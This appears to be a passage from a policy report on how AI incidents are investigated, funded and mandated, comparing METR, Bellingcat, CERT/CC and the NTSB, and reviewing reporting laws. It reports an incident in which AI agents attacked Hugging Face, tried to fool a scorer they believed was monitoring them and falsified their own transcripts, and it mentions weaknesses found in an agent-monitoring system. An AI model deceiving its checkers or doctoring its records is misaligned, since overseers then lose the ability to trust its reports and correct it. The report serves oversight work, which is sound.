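CERTs have good procedures, but the confidentiality they owe companies makes them less credible when they handle incidents. Readers could check CERT/CC's note on Transformers against public code, but they would have to trust a CERT's findings if those were based on a company's confidential transcripts.

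Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because a strength in one area makes up for only some weaknesses in others. Published data can make up for doubtful motives, since even a hostile reader can repeat the work. But the best-known failure of crowd investigation showed that independent investigators still need to be competent.

### The Boston Marathon bombing

On 15 April 2013, two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 250. The next day, Reddit users opened a forum called findbostonbombers, where thousands of people were soon searching photographs of the crowd for suspicious faces. GBH's *Social Media's Rush to Judgment in the Boston Bombings* (2013) describes how two teenage runners who had nothing to do with the attack ended up on the front page of the New York Post after their pictures had circulated among these amateurs.

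The FBI released photographs of its two real suspects on 18 April, partly to stop the false accusations, according to Santa Clara University's *Social Media and the Boston Marathon Bombing*. Soon afterwards, a Reddit user suggested that one of them was Sunil Tripathi, a Brown University student who had been missing for a month. The forum had a rule against naming suspects without evidence, but its moderators left the post up. A woman who said she had been his classmate also saw a likeness. Overnight, people on Twitter falsely claimed that the police had named him over their radio, and a journalist passed his name on to a much larger audience.

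The bombers were two brothers with no connection to Tripathi, who had died on 16 March, a month before the attack. His family, who had put his picture online to help find him, received hate messages.

The crowd was large but had hardly any independent evidence. One person's impression of a face was repeated as a classmate's opinion and then as a supposed police report, and each repetition looked like confirmation. Nobody had to approve an accusation before it spread. In an apology quoted by The World (2016), Reddit explained that it had banned personal information years earlier because such searches "frequently result in witch hunts".

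Some users had useful knowledge. One with a military background explained how someone could have built the bombs, according to TCU Magazine's *Crowdsourcing Can Lead to Solving Crimes with Police*. But *Digilantism*, an analysis of the posts by the criminologist Nhan and colleagues, found that the users neither solved the case nor gave the police significant help.

After a shooting at Brown University in December 2025, social media users again blamed the wrong person. They accused a student, who received death threats, days before police found the real gunman (Cercone, 2025, *Brown University shooting*).

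Disciplined groups search for suspects without publicly accusing anyone. The volunteers known as Sedition Hunters, who identified people in footage of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, gave unidentified people nicknames and asked members to send real names to the FBI instead of posting them. When it asks the public for help with images of child abuse, Europol, the EU's police agency, goes further and shows only objects from the background, such as a bag or a bottle, so there is no face to misidentify.

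People hunting for AI agents have mostly accused large companies, which can defend themselves. A hobbyist running an agent at home would find that harder. An agent can also sign its posts with a real person's name. Investigators should therefore share a private individual's name only with people who need it.

### Open-source evidence in court

Open-source findings have also held up in court. On 17 November 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men, in their absence, of murdering the 298 people aboard Flight MH17, and acquitted a fourth. The evidence included online footage of the missile launcher, some of which Bellingcat and other open-source investigators had located years earlier.

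The judges did not have to trust Bellingcat, because an international team of police and prosecutors had examined the footage for itself and compared it with intercepted phone calls and phone-mast records, which no volunteer could have obtained. The court accepted the footage, although Russia had called some of the videos fake.

A court could test the German wiki findings in a similar way, by comparing the posts with OpenAI's transcripts, but this might take a long time. The MH17 verdict, for example, came more than eight years after the crash.

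### The charge that AI safety nonprofits are partial

Readers can't repeat most of METR's work inside AI companies, so its independence matters more to them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. Critics also object to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI.

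Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably fail the legal independence test for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) questions the independence of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. According to the paper, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all of them. Bak-Coleman doesn't accuse particular people of bad faith, but doubts that the public would trust such an arrangement if the companies sold oil or tobacco.

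These complaints are about opposite biases. Friendships and hopes of a job could make an investigator too gentle with a company. A conviction that humanity could lose control of AI, which METR states openly in describing its mission, could make the same investigator too quick to see danger. The two biases wouldn't necessarily cancel out, because an investigator could exaggerate what the agents had done and still go easy on the managers who should have stopped them.

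METR can partly answer doubts about its independence. It relies mainly on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, although it uses a lot of free access to the companies' models. A spokesperson told Axios that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation ended. METR also publishes findings that companies are unlikely to welcome. In October, it reported that one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

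AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and that former employees are well placed to test models. Replacing the nonprofits that evaluate models would not remove the problem of evaluators having ties to AI companies. Accenture, a consulting company that Anthropic also uses as an evaluator, has a business partnership with Anthropic.

The AI Evaluator Forum has a written standard for independence, called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in it:

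- Its employment check covers only people who work for the company while evaluating it. METR could therefore answer "No" for an assessment of Anthropic even though one evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.
- It bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator financially, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, in 2025. If it still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the work.
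- It can't stop an evaluator from worrying that a harsh report will cost it future access.

Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks is METR's own disclosure, so METR wasn't hiding them. But disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it. METR's conflict-of-interest policy has a better test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Many people would if an evaluator were hoping for a job at the company, and the simplest remedy is to take that person off the assessment.

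### Publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thinks outsiders should not have to rely on an evaluator's private judgement. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify cleanly. Cotra concludes that investigators should work like scientists, gathering evidence on the important questions and publishing as much of it as they can.

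If outside investigators publish their evidence and methods, readers still have to trust that they aren't lying, but can make the difficult judgements themselves. If the investigators publish only a verdict, it is very hard to tell whether the investigation was any good. Publishing the evidence and methods also makes it easier to spot weak investigators, and harder for a company to get away with choosing overly friendly ones.

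This is the best reply to the charge of partiality, because it doesn't depend on who the investigators' friends are, but it has limits in practice. OpenAI allowed the August investigators to publish only some of the quotations they wanted, and the investigators did not share their code or the instructions they gave to the AI models that read the transcripts. Cotra says that a careful reader's interpretation of the report is "about as good as mine". That seems fair for the agents' motives, which the report documents with quotations, but less convincing for estimates that depended on AI readers, because no outsider can repeat them.

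Publication also can't reveal evidence that investigators never received or had to leave out. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, evaluators currently have to justify in advance how each piece of information they want to publish is closely connected to misalignment. A detail whose importance becomes clear only later will probably stay secret.

### Standards for auditors

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argued that transparency could not be enough, because companies have good reasons to keep some evidence confidential and it takes experts to interpret it. They proposed rules to make the auditors themselves easier to trust:

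- Lead auditors would own no direct stake in the company, and people moving between companies and auditors would wait out a cooling-off period.
- An auditor's pay would not depend on the result, and no single client would provide too much of its income. Other industries typically set the limit at 10% or 15%.
- Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.
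- An accreditation programme would certify auditors, and a separate body would inspect their work and could revoke their credentials. The United States created such a body for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal.

The field has few experts, so if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many of them, the proposal would let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical work under a lead auditor. That is practical, but some people could still move quickly from AI companies to investigating them. The paper's contributors also include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would have to follow these rules.

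Brundage and colleagues also describe four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can use | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | The model through an ordinary interface, and limited documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months at least | Deeper access, samples of logs, and staff interviews | Long-running concealment and secret training runs |
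| 3 | Several years | All models and any relevant record | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. In January they thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 if large investments began quickly.

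These levels don't suit incident inquiries well. They mainly express confidence about a company's current risks, while an incident inquiry concerns a past event, and some of the evidence may be gone however long the investigators stay. The August inquiry at OpenAI doesn't match any of the levels. Six days on site is short even for level 1, and the investigators couldn't run the main model, but they read about 1,300 transcripts, which is closer to level 2. A single grade would also hide that they had strong evidence about the agents but lacked evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. An incident report would do better to state its confidence in each finding.

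At Levels 1 and 2, auditors also assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. A company has more reason than usual to hide something after a serious incident, so investigators need to test for missing evidence even in a short inquiry, as they did at OpenAI.

Other parts of the proposal would work well after an incident. A serious incident would trigger a review, and auditors could widen its scope as they learned more. At OpenAI, the agreed list of seven questions prevented this. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditors would document its objections and include them in the final record where appropriate. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count that against it. Some evaluators already document changes in a similar way. When METR (2026) updated its review of an Anthropic risk report, it published both versions, with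 an appendix on the differences.

Accreditation may not satisfy people who distrust private auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems in high-risk American industries. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the possible harm to others was high, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. In aviation, they are heavily involved in designing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only oversee the auditors. A serious AI incident looks more like the aviation case, although the study did not test which division of work produces the best audits.

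## What investigations cost and how long they take

Outside investigators need money before an incident happens, because they can't find and train people in the week after it. The amounts and sources vary widely. The table compares four organisations, including the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the public body that investigates transport accidents in the United States.

| Organisation | Latest figure | Who provides most of it |
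|---|---|---|
| Bellingcat | €5.0 million spent in 2024 | Foundations and other nonprofits |
| METR | About $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026 | Donors |
| CERT/CC | No separate public figure | The US government, by contract |
| NTSB | $145 million requested for 2027 | The US Congress |

### How each source of money can fail

Bellingcat started in 2014 with just under £60,000 from a crowdfunding campaign. In 2024 its income was €10.66 million, more than twice what it had budgeted, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. Other nonprofits gave €8.30 million of that, up from €2.32 million the year before. Grants that more than triple in a year can also fall quickly, so it made sense for Bellingcat to save the surplus. At the end of 2024 it had almost €8 million in reserves, enough for about 19 months at that year's rate of spending.

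Bellingcat would struggle to cover its costs from its own earnings. Workshops, talks and media productions brought in about €720,000, a seventh of its spending. Its 104 volunteers save it a lot in wages, but it needs staff to recruit, train and check them, and only about 50 were active in a typical month. Some of its supporters prefer to stay anonymous, so readers can't check whether those supporters have a stake in a case.

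METR has raised much more, with new commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors. The $71 million has to cover evaluations and risk assessments as well as incidents, and donors may pay it over several years. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, even those they direct someone else to make, according to its *Why donate?*. This policy rules out many wealthy people who care about the subject.

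METR's main difficulty is finding people. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but that there weren't enough qualified researchers, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR had 35 staff, and Barnes wanted the team to be several times larger. It was offering salaries of up to $503,000.

CERT/CC depends on the federal government for funding. The Defense Department pays Carnegie Mellon University to run the Software Engineering Institute, under a contract that it renewed in 2015 for up to ten years and $1.73 billion. CERT/CC is only a small part of the institute, so that figure is a poor guide to what the team costs. CISA, which sponsors CERT/CC's database of flaws, also pays for the CVE catalogue.

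On 15 April 2025, MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the catalogue, warned that its funding contract would expire the next day. Security teams worldwide had been relying on a single American agency, CISA, to pay for the catalogue. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. Some members of the catalogue's board announced a new foundation that could run it with money from several sources.

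CISA then lost about a third of its staff during 2025 through dismissals, buyouts and resignations. It also stopped funding a centre that shared security warnings among state and local governments, and the centre began charging its members. CERT/CC kept working, but a cut at this one agency could affect both the team that handles a flaw and the catalogue that lists it.

The NTSB depends on Congress for money, not on the airlines it investigates. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the NTSB asks for $145 million for its normal work and another $42 million to move its headquarters. A hiring freeze and departures had reduced its staff from 445 in the 2024 financial year to 416 by the end of September 2025. The NTSB says it would have to cut safety staff significantly if Congress refused the extra money for the move.

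The NTSB expects more than 1,300 new cases a year in the United States and helps with about 450 abroad. Dividing its $145 million budget by the American cases gives about $110,000 each. This average is a poor guide to the cost of a major inquiry, because a light aircraft accident may need little work while an airliner crash can occupy a large team for more than a year. The budget also pays for judges who hear pilots' appeals and for staff who help victims' families.

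### The cost of the August inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse the Hugging Face attack. They read about 1,300 transcripts, which works out at roughly $300 each. The cost per transcript was actually lower, because the computing also covered more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' board. Some of it also went on analysis that the investigators had to redo when OpenAI supplied more data.

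The $300 figure wouldn't apply to every incident, because many of these transcripts were millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. When Anthropic searched its own records, 9.2 million transcripts remained after the first filter. Reading those at $300 each would have cost about $2.8 billion. Most were presumably much shorter, but investigators of a large incident would still need cheap ways to rule out irrelevant transcripts.

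Wages probably cost much less than computing. Three people worked on the inquiry over four weeks, which is twelve weeks of work in total if they did little else. Soon afterwards, METR advertised for a cyberforensics specialist at $402,048 to $578,583 a year (Ottenheimer, 2026, *METR DFIR Role*). At the midpoint of that range, about $490,000, twelve weeks' pay is roughly $113,000. Even if benefits and office costs doubled that, the AI analysis would have cost more. The NTSB, by contrast, spends about 74% of its normal budget on its employees.

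METR could have paid the $400,000 itself, which would have removed one reason to doubt its independence. It would still have needed OpenAI's cooperation, because AI companies limit how fast a customer can use their models. OpenAI allowed the investigators 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit, 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. A calculation that took an hour at the last limit could have taken ten hours at the first. Investigators could avoid these limits by running an open-weight model themselves, but they would then have to buy or rent enough machines.

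The estimate also leaves out OpenAI's own costs. Its staff collected the data, and nine of its researchers answered the investigators' questions in some depth. A large developer can probably spare staff for this more easily than a start-up could.

### A yearly budget for a team of twelve

The illustrative budget below is for a nonprofit that sets up a team of twelve to investigate four incidents a year, each with about as much to read as the Hugging Face attack. Investigators' pay and the cost of AI analysis come from the August inquiry and METR's advertisement, and the other figures are assumptions.

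| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eight investigators | $490,000 each | $3.92 million |
| A manager, a lawyer, an editor and a security engineer | $250,000 each | $1.00 million |
| Benefits and payroll taxes | 25% of pay | $1.23 million |
| AI analysis | $400,000 for each incident | $1.60 million |
| Secure equipment and evidence storage | Fixed sum | $0.50 million |
| Office, travel, insurance and outside legal advice | Fixed sum | $1.00 million |
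| Reserve | 10% of the items above | $0.93 million |
| **Total** | | **About $10.2 million** |

The team would cost about $10 million a year, or about $2.5 million per incident. The annual cost is 7% of what the NTSB is seeking for its normal work in 2027, and twice the roughly $5 million that METR (2025) estimated one of its main research areas could use in 2026. METR's new funding commitments would cover the team for about seven years if METR spent them on nothing else.

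The investigators would have much more time than Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had for the August inquiry, which took about three months of work. Eight people provide 96 months of work a year, or 24 for each incident. They could use the extra time to interview staff, rerun the models and search the training data. Reruns would need more computing, and if that cost as much as reading the transcripts, the total would rise to about $11.9 million.

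Pay makes the biggest difference to the total. The NTSB's request allows about $241,000 in pay and benefits for each full-time post. At that rate, the team would cost about $6.6 million, but it would have to recruit people whom METR struggles to attract even at much higher salaries. The team's twelve members would equal a third of METR's whole staff, so hiring them might take years even with full funding. Hiring from computer forensics and accident investigation would help, because those fields have more experienced people than AI evaluation does.

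The team would be unwise to save money on security. According to Ottenheimer, someone stole one of METR's access keys for AI models earlier in 2026 and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. That is more than the computing cost of the entire August inquiry, and a thief who got into a team's evidence store could do more harm.

### Paying investigators without controlling them

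Several companies could reduce the influence of any one of them by paying into a fund that chooses the investigators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes this for assessments of AI models. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. The smallest of these contributions could almost cover the cost of the team of twelve.

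An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set standards for the assessors and pay them directly. Assessors would rotate between companies after a fixed period and have a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, provide the initial funding.

The plan would need some changes to work for incidents. An assessor can schedule its work, but an incident team has to be ready between incidents, so the fund would have to pay for that time too. Capital spending is also an awkward measure, because some AI developers rent much of their computing instead of building data centres. The larger problem is that companies could leave a voluntary fund after a harsh report, so even though they would give up control over a single investigator, together they could still threaten the fund.

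A levy, which is a payment required by law, would prevent that. The board that oversees American financial auditors gets most of its money from fees on public companies, based largely on their size. A company can't stop paying because it dislikes an inspection. Governments could charge AI developers in a similar way and pass the money to an investigation board or to approved nonprofits. This would require a new law, and companies would lobby over the rate, which legislators could later reduce.

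Insurers might also pay, since they want to know why accidents happen and how likely they are to recur. Koivula and Tlaie point to the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than twenty businesspeople founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Boiler explosions were local and fairly common, so insurers could learn from them, but AI accidents are harder to price because they could affect many customers in many countries at once.

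Insurers also have reasons to favour one finding over another. If a policy covers a model's mistakes but not an employee's recklessness, the insurer saves money when investigators blame the employee. It may also want to keep a report private while a claim is open. A policy could set aside money for an inquiry but let someone other than the insurer choose the investigators and publish the result.

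Public grants can pay for work that no company or insurer wants, including searches by volunteers. A volunteer may need only a few thousand dollars for computing, storage and legal advice, but needs it within days. A government could give a research council or foundation several years of funding and let it make small, quick grants. That would protect individual cases from politicians' preferences, although the government could still decline to renew the whole programme, as happened with CISA's sharing centre.

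A standing team would be safest if most of its income came from a levy and smaller amounts came from donors, because no single payer could then close it. Donations remain the quickest option because they require no new law. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support the whole field. METR's fundraising success in 2026 weakens their point about how much donors will give, but not about how long they will keep giving.

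### How long investigations take

The time an investigation takes depends heavily on where one starts counting.

| Case | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | First attempted edit, 11 May 2026 | Researchers publish, 4 September | 116 days |
| German wiki | Researchers find the posts, late August | Researchers publish, 4 September | Days or weeks |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI discloses its part, 21 July 2026 | Outside report, 26 August | 36 days |
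| Typical CERT/CC case | CERT/CC notifies the maker | CERT/CC publishes | Up to 45 days |
| Flaw in Transformers | CERT/CC notifies Hugging Face, 4 August 2026 | First advisory, 1 September | 28 days |
| Alaska Airlines accident | Accident, 5 January 2024 | NTSB preliminary report, 6 February | 32 days |
| Alaska Airlines accident | Accident, 5 January 2024 | NTSB adopts its findings, 24 June 2025 | 536 days |

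The wiki researchers look slower in the first row than in the second. They told Reuters that they had found the posts in late August, so most of the 116 days passed before they knew there was anything to investigate. The Hugging Face figure understates the time because it leaves out the attack and the time OpenAI took to discover its part in it. The outside report took 48 days, counting from the first action that Hugging Face recorded, on 9 July.

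The Alaska Airlines accident, in which a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight, is typical of the NTSB's larger cases. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report after about a month, with the basic facts but no finding on the cause. The final report often takes one to two years, while investigators test parts, interview people and look at how the companies and regulators behaved. The August inquiry at OpenAI took about as long as an NTSB preliminary report and left out many of the same questions, including whether managers had done their jobs properly.

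### Which delays money can shorten

Delays can occur in noticing the incident, telling the investigators, giving them access, analysing the evidence and clearing the report for publication.

| Delay | German wiki | Hugging Face attack | Can money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 22 days until a moderator noticed | 10 days until OpenAI noticed suspicious activity | Yes |
| Being told | 75 days from the first visits by OpenAI addresses to publication | 2 days from OpenAI's alert to its disclosure | Very little |
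| Gaining access | None, because the posts were public | 8 days to reach an agreement, then 17 until the fullest set of transcripts | A little |
| Analysis | Days or weeks | 6 days on site, plus work between visits | Yes |
| Clearance | None | About 10 days with drafts at OpenAI | A little |

In the wiki case, money would have helped most before anyone knew about the incident. A few paid people could have watched neglected public sites for sudden bursts of edits, and DseWiki's thousands of edits in June would have stood out. By late August, a larger budget could have saved the researchers a few days at most.

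OpenAI could have told the wiki's host about the agents in June by email. When a company prefers to stay quiet, a legal duty to report is more likely than extra funding to shorten this delay.

The agreement on access to OpenAI's transcripts came after eight days, but the nearly complete set did not arrive until 15 August. A developer could prepare by keeping its transcripts in a form that outsiders can search and by agreeing on standard terms before an incident. Both cost money, which the developer has to be willing to spend.

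More staff and computing can speed up analysis, but only after the evidence arrives. The AI models the investigators used produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and three people had to decide which parts to trust. Doubling the computing would have given them more pages to check.

Wijk and colleagues give the dates of each draft, which show how long clearance took. OpenAI had the first draft for one day, the second major version for five, the third for one and the final revision for three. Both reports came out together two days later. During the five-day review, OpenAI also did useful analysis by repeating the investigators' test for missing transcripts on a larger sample. A contract could give the company a fixed number of days to request redactions and let the investigators publish if it misses the deadline.

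### What investigators lose by publishing early

If Wijk and colleagues had published after their first visit, they would have missed most of the activity and made mistakes that no one outside OpenAI could have spotted. For most of the inquiry they thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the agents' messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that an agent with that name had helped organise hundreds of others. They also discovered only then that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

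Mistakes published early are hard to take back. Hugging Face assumed a hostile attacker in its first statement, and CERT/CC, in its first note on Transformers, told some users with affected versions that they were safe. Publishing early can also prompt a culprit to delete evidence, or reveal an unfixed flaw to other attackers.

Evidence can also disappear while investigators wait. If a cloud service kept its records for only 90 days, it would have deleted those of the first attempted wiki edit, made on 11 May, on 9 August, before the researchers had found anything. Records from 16 June, when the activity jumped, would have lasted until 14 September, ten days after publication. If the researchers had investigated for longer before their first announcement, other companies could have lost the chance to save those records.

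Investigators can avoid much of this by publishing in stages, as the NTSB does. A first report on an AI incident could give the dates, the systems affected and what other victims should look for in their logs, but leave out motives and causes. It should also give the share of the evidence the investigators have seen. The investigators could then test the transcripts for gaps, as Wijk and colleagues did between their first and third visits, before reporting on causes.

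## Legal duties to report and powers to compel evidence

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents to officials. These laws should help governments learn of incidents sooner, but officials will mostly be reading the company's own account. Plane crash investigators have much stronger powers, and several proposals would give similar powers to a public body for AI.

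### Which incidents developers must report

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines by the very large amount of computing used to train them. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gets into, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident;
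- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law more closely. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring.

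| Law | When it applies | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
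| AI Act, high-risk systems | In practice, not before December 2027 | National market surveillance authorities | 2 to 15 days |

If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, California requires the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, defines "undue delay" with specific deadlines. Developers that have signed it have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

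OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face attack under California's law. Nobody was hurt, so the loss of control would not count. The attack could still qualify as deception, because the agents tried to fool a scorer they believed was checking them, and some falsified their own transcripts. But OpenAI could argue that this deception didn't show a greater risk of a disaster on the scale the law describes. The European code's five-day category fits the attack better, but it may not apply either, because the Act covers models on the EU market and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the attacking.

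### What officials can do with a report

California's emergency office must review the reports it receives from developers. From 2027 it will publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. The reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law. New York's office will also report once a year. Neither state's law sets up a body to investigate incidents. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. That gives the attorney general a reason to find out whether a company reported late or lied, but not why its model misbehaved.

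The EU comes closer to having the power to investigate. Under the code, a developer's report should include a root-cause analysis. Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. But it must protect confidential information, and it has no duty to publish what it learns about an incident. In the German wiki case, the Commission would not say when OpenAI had reported.

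### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

An American airline must notify the NTSB immediately of an accident and of certain incidents that fall short of one, such as a fire in flight. The law requires the board to investigate civil aircraft accidents, whether or not the airline invites it to or officials find the case convenient.

Until investigators take over, the airline must preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and its records. It may move wreckage only to rescue people, protect the public or prevent further damage, and it should photograph or sketch the original positions first if it can. A similar rule for AI could let a developer stop its agents and rebuild its servers, provided it copied the evidence first and listed anything it lost.

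NTSB investigators can enter the site, test parts, and subpoena witnesses and documents. A court can enforce the subpoenas, but this doesn't help when the records don't exist. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane, the board wanted to know who had removed and refitted it at Boeing's factory. Boeing could find no record of the work, and its security system had recorded over the video.

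The board can't employ specialists on every aircraft, so it makes companies parties to the inquiry. The manufacturer might supply engineers, and the airline might supply pilots. Lawyers and insurers can't represent a party. The companies help collect facts and may propose findings, but they don't write the board's analysis or vote on the cause. They must also keep unpublished information confidential. After Boeing discussed the Alaska inquiry with reporters in June 2024, the board cut off the company's access to investigative information and said it would subpoena Boeing to appear at a hearing. Boeing had much less control over the Alaska inquiry than OpenAI had over the August inquiry.

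The NTSB looks for causes and leaves punishment to others. It can recommend repairs, but it can't order them or fine a company. In lawsuits for damages, the parties can't use the board's report on the cause as evidence, although they can use its investigators' factual reports. This gives companies less reason to dispute the wording of the board's report, and injured people can still sue using other evidence.

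### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government tried a weaker version of this model for cyberattacks. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it started work the next year inside the Department of Homeland Security. Its members came from government and companies. It had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to give it evidence voluntarily.

The board published three reports. The first, in 2022, covered a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used worldwide. The second, in 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into large technology companies.

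The third, in 2024, examined how hackers linked to China had read American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service. The board found that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. While the board was asking questions, Microsoft corrected its public explanation of how the hackers had probably stolen a crucial key, because it had no evidence for it. So a board without subpoena power can produce a harsh and useful report, at least when the company cooperates. Microsoft sells a lot of software to the government, which may have encouraged it to cooperate.

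The board chose its cases less well. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, a Russian espionage campaign that had reached several government departments, but it never reviewed that attack. Its industry members also created conflicts of interest. The deputy chair, for example, was an executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft.

In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. The board existed under a presidential order, so the administration could end its work with a letter. To end the NTSB's work the same way, Congress would have to change the law that the agency exists under.

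### Three proposals for an AI investigation board

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared reporting systems in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. Voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. Transport had boards that looked for root causes. CSET recommended that AI incident reporting combine mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public and journalists. The German wiki's moderator could have reported as a member of the public. Under its proposal, CSET would also have an independent agency investigate significant incidents and recommend safety improvements.

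Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research made a narrower proposal in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), which covers only extreme threats, such as a large cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose such a threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the system and its documents to find the cause, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

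This definition includes near misses, because an event can disprove a safety claim without hurting anyone. It also lets developers influence what they must report, since a vague argument contains fewer claims that an event could weaken. Ortega's plan covers only publicly released systems, so it would have excluded the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write safety cases for internal use too, and after July 2026 it would be hard to justify leaving internal use out.

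In September 2026, after the outside report on the Hugging Face attack, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called in The Guardian for a federal investigative body modelled on the NTSB. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes their complaint that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. The body they propose would have the power to compel documents and testimony, staff able to examine the systems involved, and permission to work with outside experts such as METR. It would open an inquiry only when clear triggers were met, and would confine it to the incident.

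Ortega's agency could order repairs, but a board like the NTSB could only recommend them. The power to order repairs gets faults fixed sooner, but it also gives a company more reason to dispute the findings. It also makes the agency partly responsible for the safeguards it will have to examine after the next accident. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s to avoid that problem. An AI board would be easier to trust if it also left a regulator to order repairs.

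### Objections and replies

AI companies will worry about trade secrets, since a transcript can reveal how they train and test their models. Arnold and Llerena propose giving certain confidential information legal protection. Aviation law offers a useful precedent. The NTSB may not release cockpit audio, but it can publish the parts of the transcript that matter to the accident. An AI board could publish agents' reasoning in the same way. The board would decide which parts mattered, whereas the company decided in the August inquiry at OpenAI.

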